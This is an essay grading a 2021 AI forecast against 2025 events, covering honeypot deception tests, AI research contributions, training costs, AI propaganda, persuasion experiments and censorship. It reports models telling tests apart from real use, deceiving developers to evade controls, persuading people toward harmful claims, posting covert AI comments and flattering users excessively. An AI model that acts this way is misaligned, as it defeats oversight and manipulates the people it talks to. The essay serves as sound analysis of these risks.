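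Kokotajlo responded by asking whether anyone could get a chatbot to endorse Islam sincerely, without just ordering it to repeat the words. He had tried briefly, without success on Claude and with perhaps a little on ChatGPT. In 2026 he told Collier that he had "mostly succeeded" with ChatGPT after a lot of coaxing. He may have meant a later attempt, but either one was an informal trial by the person who made the prediction. Sotala's example is better evidence that models go along with the user, though, unlike the blackmail tests, it took several turns of steering.

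The prediction of honeypot tests with confusing results scores a 2, even though the work began slightly early. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published a prominent set of these tests in December 2024.

It is less clear that people shrugged off the results. The general public didn't come close to panicking, and critics dismissed the tests for roughly the reason Kokotajlo gave, but researchers took them more seriously. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests 58% of the time, so it altered the model's internal activity to suppress that awareness. *AI in 2025* reports that misbehaviour on artificial honeypots then rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. In METR's *Notes* for November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor report that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from tests of ability, often because they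 spot the honeypot.

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. It exempts deception in tests designed to elicit it. So the legislature treated deception as a real danger but discounted the kind of evidence that honeypots provide. The prediction of indifference scores a 1.

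### New ideas

Kokotajlo wrote that AI would not be smart enough in 2025 to produce particularly helpful new ideas. He was mainly discussing alignment research, but he worded the claim generally, and it was less accurate for mathematics.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs, an automatic test scores them, and the models modify the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. In November, OpenAI published a collection of scientific case studies with GPT-5 that included four new mathematical results, which mathematicians had checked.

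*AI in 2025* judges that AI's contributions to mathematics that year drew new conclusions from known facts and techniques, nearly always with a lot of human steering. It adds that most human mathematics probably fits the same description. The claim scores a 1 for mathematics, and it was soon out of date because AI solved much harder problems in 2026.

AI helped alignment research mostly by doing work that people had designed. In 2025, Anthropic built agents that investigated models with deliberately planted flaws. One agent working alone found the underlying problem in 13% of attempts, and pooling many investigations raised this to 42%. The agents save researchers time, but researchers came up with the exercise. No well-known alignment idea from 2025 seems to have come from an AI, so Kokotajlo's low expectations score a 2. The one lucky exception he allowed for doesn't appear to have happened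 either.

He was more specific about LessWrong, predicting that at least one post with more than 100 points would turn out to be mostly written by an AI. When Collier asked him about it, neither of them could remember one, and no such case has become well known. One could still have gone undetected. In March 2025 the site's moderators had announced that pasting in an essay by a language model would not usually meet their standards, which gave anyone who did it a reason to keep quiet. But Kokotajlo's wording implies that people find out, so the prediction provisionally scores a 0.

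### The cost of training

The prediction about cost is the only one in the 2025 section with a full calculation. In this calculation, better algorithms and data cut the cost of a billion-dollar training run tenfold, and cheaper hardware cuts it tenfold again, to ten million dollars. A tenfold improvement over five years is about 58% a year, since 1.58⁵ ≈ 10.

Kokotajlo started from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, or 3.7-fold over five years. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, which is equivalent to a 13-fold improvement over five years. Cotra lowered the rate because she expected slower progress on harder problems.

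In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argues that this was Cotra's biggest mistake. He puts the real rate of algorithmic progress at 200% a year, so efficiency triples annually. Progress tends to be faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't already found the easy improvements, and the image task was easy. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. Alexander added in a reply to a reader that the study she used was the only one on the subject available at the time.

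If efficiency tripled every year, it improved 243-fold (3⁵) in five years. With hardware ten times cheaper, the billion-dollar run would then cost about $400,000, and Kokotajlo's figure of $10 million would be 24 times too high.

Hardware probably improved more slowly than that. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that AI chips' performance per dollar rises by about 30% a year, or 3.7-fold over five years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Epoch researchers, estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table shows what a billion-dollar run from 2020 would cost in 2025 under several of these assumptions.

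| Progress in algorithms | Improvement over five years | Cost if hardware is 10 times cheaper | Cost if hardware is 3.7 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year (Cotra) | 3.7-fold | $27 million | $73 million |
| 58% a year (Kokotajlo) | 10-fold | $10 million | $27 million |
| Halving every 14 months | 20-fold | $5 million | $14 million |
| Halving every 8 months | 181-fold | $550,000 | $1.5 million |
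| Tripling every year | 243-fold | $410,000 | $1.1 million |

Kokotajlo was too cautious by a factor of roughly 7 to 24 on the central estimates. His figure is nearly right if we use the slow end of Epoch AI's range and also assume slower hardware progress.

Researchers disagree about how to measure progress in algorithms. Most estimates compare models from different years, but the companies with the biggest training runs may also have the best algorithms. If they do, a simple comparison underestimates progress, because it attributes some of the benefit of better algorithms to the extra computation. It overestimates progress if the best algorithms come from developers with less computation.

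The gain also depends on the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tested many of the improvements on small models and could explain only a small part of the gain that Epoch AI had estimated. Most of what they could explain came from changes that help more as models grow, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That switch happened before 2020, so a long-run average that includes it may overstate progress in the five years Kokotajlo was forecasting. But his claim is about giant models, where the gains are largest.

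Researchers can also measure progress by how well a model predicts text or by how well it does on tests. Measured progress is much faster with test scores, but they include the benefits of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Kokotajlo was forecasting the cost of pre-training, so text prediction is the better measure for his claim.

DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough check against a real model. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that the model's training took 2.788 million GPU hours, which comes to $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and salaries, and nobody ran a billion-dollar training run in 2020 to compare it with. But it shows that a few million dollars could pay for the final training run of a competitive model, which makes Kokotajlo's ten million look reasonable or a little high. He was right to predict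 a dramatic fall in costs and was closer than Cotra on algorithms, but he was probably far off on how far costs would fall, so the prediction scores a 1.

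## AI propaganda and censorship

Grading Kokotajlo on propaganda and censorship in 2025 requires inferring his predictions from what he wrote under 2024 and 2026. Reviewers often list these predictions among his failures, but they usually treat them as one prediction, even though some parts held up much better than others.

### What the scenario implies for 2025

In its section on 2024, *What 2026 looks like* describes Russia and others using language models to produce propaganda more cheaply. In this scenario, fake accounts that use AI boost much of the political content on Twitter and Reddit. Political campaigns test which headlines get the most clicks, and also train models to write whatever polls show will move readers towards a chosen opinion.

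In the forecast, censorship works in a similar way. Neural networks scan posts for hate speech and a growing list of other things. The newsfeed algorithm is rewarded when users become less likely to write something censorable in the next 48 hours, and chatbots are rewarded partly for convincing people to hold "better views". China uses these tools more eagerly than the West. A "growing, bipartisan movement" worries about AI propaganda and censorship, and Russia tries to divide it by setting people who fear censorship against people who fear Russian interference.

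In Kokotajlo's forecast, propaganda has become more powerful "surprisingly fast" by 2026. Many countries regulate it, but the rules have large gaps. The internet is divided into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. Kokotajlo reasoned that the necessary AI would be expensive, so small companies would use Google's AI and accept Google's restrictions. In his example, Mormons who want different rules build a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email, social network and payment system.

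This implies more and better propaganda in 2025 than in 2024, wider automated censorship, some new rules and the first signs of separate territories. There are four main claims to grade: people produced a lot of AI propaganda, it changed opinions, AI-enabled censorship grew, and the public and politicians treated both as serious problems.

### How much propaganda people made

AI companies publish reports on the propagandists they catch. By October 2025 OpenAI had shut down more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including scammers and hackers as well as propagandists. Its June 2025 report described operations that probably came from China, Russia and Iran, and one it traced to a marketing company in the Philippines. One Chinese group used ChatGPT to write both posts and the replies to them, to make it look like people were having a discussion. The group also used ChatGPT to write performance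 reviews of its own work.

Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial operation had used Claude to run over 100 fake accounts for clients with different political aims. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should like, share or reply to a real person's post. This is close to the astroturfing Kokotajlo described.

These operations mostly reached few people. The operation in Anthropic's case had contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of its posts went viral. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said AI had generally not brought the operations more engagement. Meta said it had removed networks from China, Iran and Romania in early 2025 before they built real audiences on its apps.

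The reports cover only the operations that companies caught, and the most skilful propagandists are probably the hardest to catch. Propagandists can also run open models on their own computers, where no company sees what they write. The safeguards on commercial models don't reliably stop them either. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to persuade a simulated user of 600 claims, and many tried even when the claims promoted conspiracy theories or serious crimes.

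*Generative propaganda* is an outside study of one real campaign, a website with ties to Russia. After the site adopted AI, it published more disinformation on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the articles as persuasive as before. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* notes that Russia's Internet Research Agency needed a team of 400 to publish almost 1,000 items a week around the 2016 US election. AI lets far fewer people do much of that work.

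The claim that people widely produced AI propaganda scores a 2. Nobody has shown that the propaganda boosted "much" of the political content on Twitter or Reddit, as it does in Kokotajlo's scenario.

Kokotajlo predicted that campaigns would be using AI heavily before the 2024 election, but for advertising he was about two years early. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that political groups had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in that year's US midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. That implies they spent roughly $60,000 in 2024, although campaigns may also have used AI in ways that this count misses.

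### Whether it changed opinions

Propaganda can reach many people without persuading them. The Internet Research Agency's 2016 material reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. But Eady and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful relationship between Americans' exposure to the agency's Twitter accounts and changes in their attitudes, polarisation or voting. A small group of users, mostly strong Republicans, saw most of the posts.

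AI is more persuasive in a conversation than in a single message, at least in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and about 40% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

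One of their methods resembles the scenario's advanced propaganda, which learns from its audience's reactions. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had it choose among at least 12 replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for models from the leading companies. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.3 points over just telling it to be persuasive.

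Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, but that nearly 30% of the factual claims it produced would be inaccurate. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

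*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate in a real election. The table combines its results on voting with the sample sizes and opinion shifts from Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) and AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

| Election | Participants | Shift among opposing voters, on a 100-point scale | Gap in stated vote between people who talked to rival chatbots |
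|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | 1.5 to 3.9 | 2 to 3 percentage points |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 | 8 to 10 percentage points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 | 6 to 9 percentage points |

The last column overstates each chatbot's effect because it compares people whom chatbots had pushed in opposite directions. In Canada, for example, support for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, differed by 9.8 points between the two groups, but talking to the chatbot that favored him raised his support by 7.2 points from its earlier level. When the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts, the gain was only 2.5 points.

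These are still large effects. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. But an effect on everyone in an experiment can be tiny in a whole electorate. The share of votes a campaign gains is roughly

*G* = *r* × *s* × *k*

where *r* is the share of voters who have the conversation, *s* is the average change in their chance of voting for the candidate, and *k* is the share of that change that lasts until election day. In the US experiment *s* was about two percentage points at most, and about a third of the shift in candidate preference lasted a month. If 5% of voters had such a conversation, the campaign would gain about 33 votes per 100,000. That could decide a very close race, but the other side can use chatbots too.

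The hard part is getting people to have the conversation. The experiments used volunteers, and Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, and doubted that many would choose to sit through a long, fact-heavy argument about politics. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of finding an audience, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. It concluded that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democracy, because reaching people on a large scale was so difficult. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), an experiment with 3,600 people in the US and Britain, found that voters may hold it against a campaign if it uses a chatbot to persuade them.

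Changing an opinion is also easier than changing what someone does. David Rand, a senior researcher on both large experiments, told AFP that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes" (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) partly addresses this, since its participants could sign real petitions after talking to an AI that hid its purpose. But signing a petition takes seconds, which is less effort than voting weeks later.

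However, an experiment with a single conversation can't measure the effect of seeing the same claim for months. People are more likely to believe what they have heard repeatedly, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines how AI could reword one message so that many accounts can repeat it. Such accounts can go unnoticed. In April 2025 the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over several months. Very few users seem to have realised that they were arguing with AI. The researchers claimed in an unpublished draft that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did, though the rate would surely be lower elsewhere, because people visit that forum to have their views challenged.

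The claim that AI propaganda changed opinions on a large scale scores a 1 only because the evidence is thin. No study has found a campaign that did so in 2025, but few studies could have detected one.

### Censorship in the United States and China

American platforms moved away from the scenario in 2025. That January, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the US and lifted some restrictions on posts about immigration and gender. It also narrowed its automated scanning to illegal content and serious harms such as terrorism and fraud, and otherwise waited for users to report a post. Meta said 10% to 20% of its removals might have been mistakes. It had begun using language models to recheck some posts before removing them, so in those cases it was using AI to censor less.

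Federal policy moved in the same direction, though less consistently. On his first day in office, President Trump signed an order forbidding federal officials to help suppress Americans' lawful speech. In July he signed another, against "woke AI", which told agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The second order is closer to the scenario than its language about neutrality suggests, because it used government money to influence what chatbots say about politics. In March, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to find foreign students whose social media posts appeared to support Hamas, and cancel their visas. This punishes speech rather than removing it, but it probably discourages people from posting.

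There is little sign that companies trained chatbots to improve their users' political views. OpenAI's published rules for its models, revised in February 2025, forbade them to steer users towards an agenda of their own. The most blatant case of political tampering that year involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Kokotajlo told Collier that anyone seriously trying to influence voters would instead give a model "a very slight tilt", which outsiders would struggle to detect. He doesn't think companies are doing this, partly because no whistleblower has reported it.

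The forecast did much better in China. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 on a leaked set of 133,000 examples for teaching a language model to flag sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. A language model can often recognise veiled criticism and satire that a filter for banned words misses. Chinese law also requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek-R1 refused about 85% of the 1,360 questions that the testing company Promptfoo gave it on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. A Chinese developer told Collier that this censorship was a crude outer layer, and that the models underneath reflected much the same training data as Western ones.

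The claim would score a 2 for China alone and a 0 for American platforms alone, so it scores a 1 overall. Kokotajlo expected China to go further than the West, but he also expected both to move in the same direction.

### The divided internet

The Western internet did not split into left and right territories. Conservatives have Truth Social, and many left-wing users moved to Bluesky after Musk bought Twitter, now X. But few Americans use either platform. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 84% of American adults used YouTube and 71% Facebook, compared with 4% for Bluesky and 3% for Truth Social. Kokotajlo regards the many left-wing users still on X as evidence against his forecast.

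The other two territories are more real. China's was well established by 2021. Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in 2022, and in 2025 it restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram while promoting a state-backed messaging app called Max. But governments created these divisions mainly by passing laws and blocking websites, whereas Kokotajlo attributed the split partly to the cost of building AI. When a reader objected in 2021 that a divided internet would take longer, he conceded that predicting a complete right-wing internet by about 2024 was probably too bold. The split of the Western internet, the novel part of the prediction, scores a 0 for 2025.

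### Public and political concern

In surveys, many people say they are worried about false information. Pew reported in April 2025 that 66% of American adults and 70% of AI experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Later that year, a median of 72% across 25 countries called false information online a major threat to their country. The World Economic Forum's survey of more than 900 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk over the next two years, as it had in 2024.

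None of these figures measures concern about AI propaganda alone. Inaccurate information includes a chatbot's unintentional errors, and most false information online can be produced without AI. In the World Economic Forum's survey, harm from AI technologies ranked only 31st over the same two years.

Concern also looks much weaker when people choose the subject themselves. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, they mostly named the government, the economy and immigration, and hardly anyone mentioned AI. A person can sincerely call misinformation a major threat and still not vote, donate or protest because of it.

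In 2025 the US government cut back its work against foreign propaganda. The Justice Department disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence in February, and in April the State Department closed its office that tracked foreign disinformation, accusing it of censoring Americans. This looks a lot like the quarrel in the scenario, in which one side sees the fight against Russian interference as an excuse for censorship, but it is the opposite of a bipartisan movement against both propaganda and censorship.

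State governments did more. By 2025, 28 states had laws on deepfakes in political messages, with different definitions and penalties. In August, a federal judge struck down a California law that required platforms to block some of these deepfakes. Kokotajlo's prediction of patchy rules was accurate, even a little early. Overall, concern scores a 1 because it was widespread but shallow, and the two parties disagreed about what the problem was.

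### Why the forecast went wrong, if it did

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that a rise in AI-generated propaganda "failed to materialize". There was already plenty of evidence by April 2025 that production had risen, so he is wrong on that point, but his claim is more reasonable if he meant propaganda that visibly changed public life.

Kokotajlo's own assessment has changed over time. In late 2022 he became a little less worried but couldn't say why, and suggested that he might be in a more optimistic mood. Commenting on *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* in 2025, he admitted that the Mormon internet "totally didn't happen", then joked that X and Truth Social might mean things were on track after all. In 2026 he told Collier that he had "basically missed this", but with "huge error bars". He couldn't tell whether the effect was negligible or as large as he had predicted, because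 the people who run bot networks don't publish their results. Collier added that X has data on bots but doesn't share it.

Kokotajlo used to attribute the error to governments, companies and campaigns adopting the technology more slowly than he had feared, but he now doubts that explanation. The threat reports support his doubts, at least for governments. His newer explanation is that many technology companies openly favoured the left in their moderation in 2021, and he expected them to use AI to do so more effectively. Instead, favouring the left became unfashionable, and some companies moved towards Trump.

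The timing fits reasonably well. Twitter stopped enforcing its rules on COVID-19 misinformation in November 2022, a few weeks after Musk bought it, and YouTube stopped removing false claims about the 2020 election in June 2023. The retreat from moderation began well before Trump's return, although his victory probably sped it up. The scenario has Kamala Harris winning in 2024, which would have given companies less reason to change course. It also makes sense that conservatives felt less need for a separate internet once they were more welcome on the existing one.

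But this explains only the parts of the forecast that depended on American companies. Russian propagandists didn't need Facebook to favour the left, and weaker moderation should have made their work easier. The difficulty of getting people's attention better explains their modest results. AI made posts much cheaper to write, but readers have no more time than before, and every other propagandist can write more posts too.

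Some readers think the forecast came true in less visible ways. In 2025, one told Kokotajlo that AI-assisted persuasion seemed to be distorting the information environment. Kokotajlo replied that he basically agreed with the reader's assessment, which also covered other parts of the scenario. Another reader, commenting on Collier's interview, pointed to chatbots that flatter people until they think less critically, automated removal of posts before anyone sees them, and social media accounts secretly run by AI agents.

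In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become excessively flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. OpenAI had rewarded a model for pleasing people and changed how it talked to a very large number of them, which is part of the mechanism Kokotajlo described. But OpenAI was not trying to change anyone's political opinions. Kokotajlo distinguished between political and commercial uses in 2021, when he wrote that such methods "wouldn't be so bad" if companies only used them to sell things.
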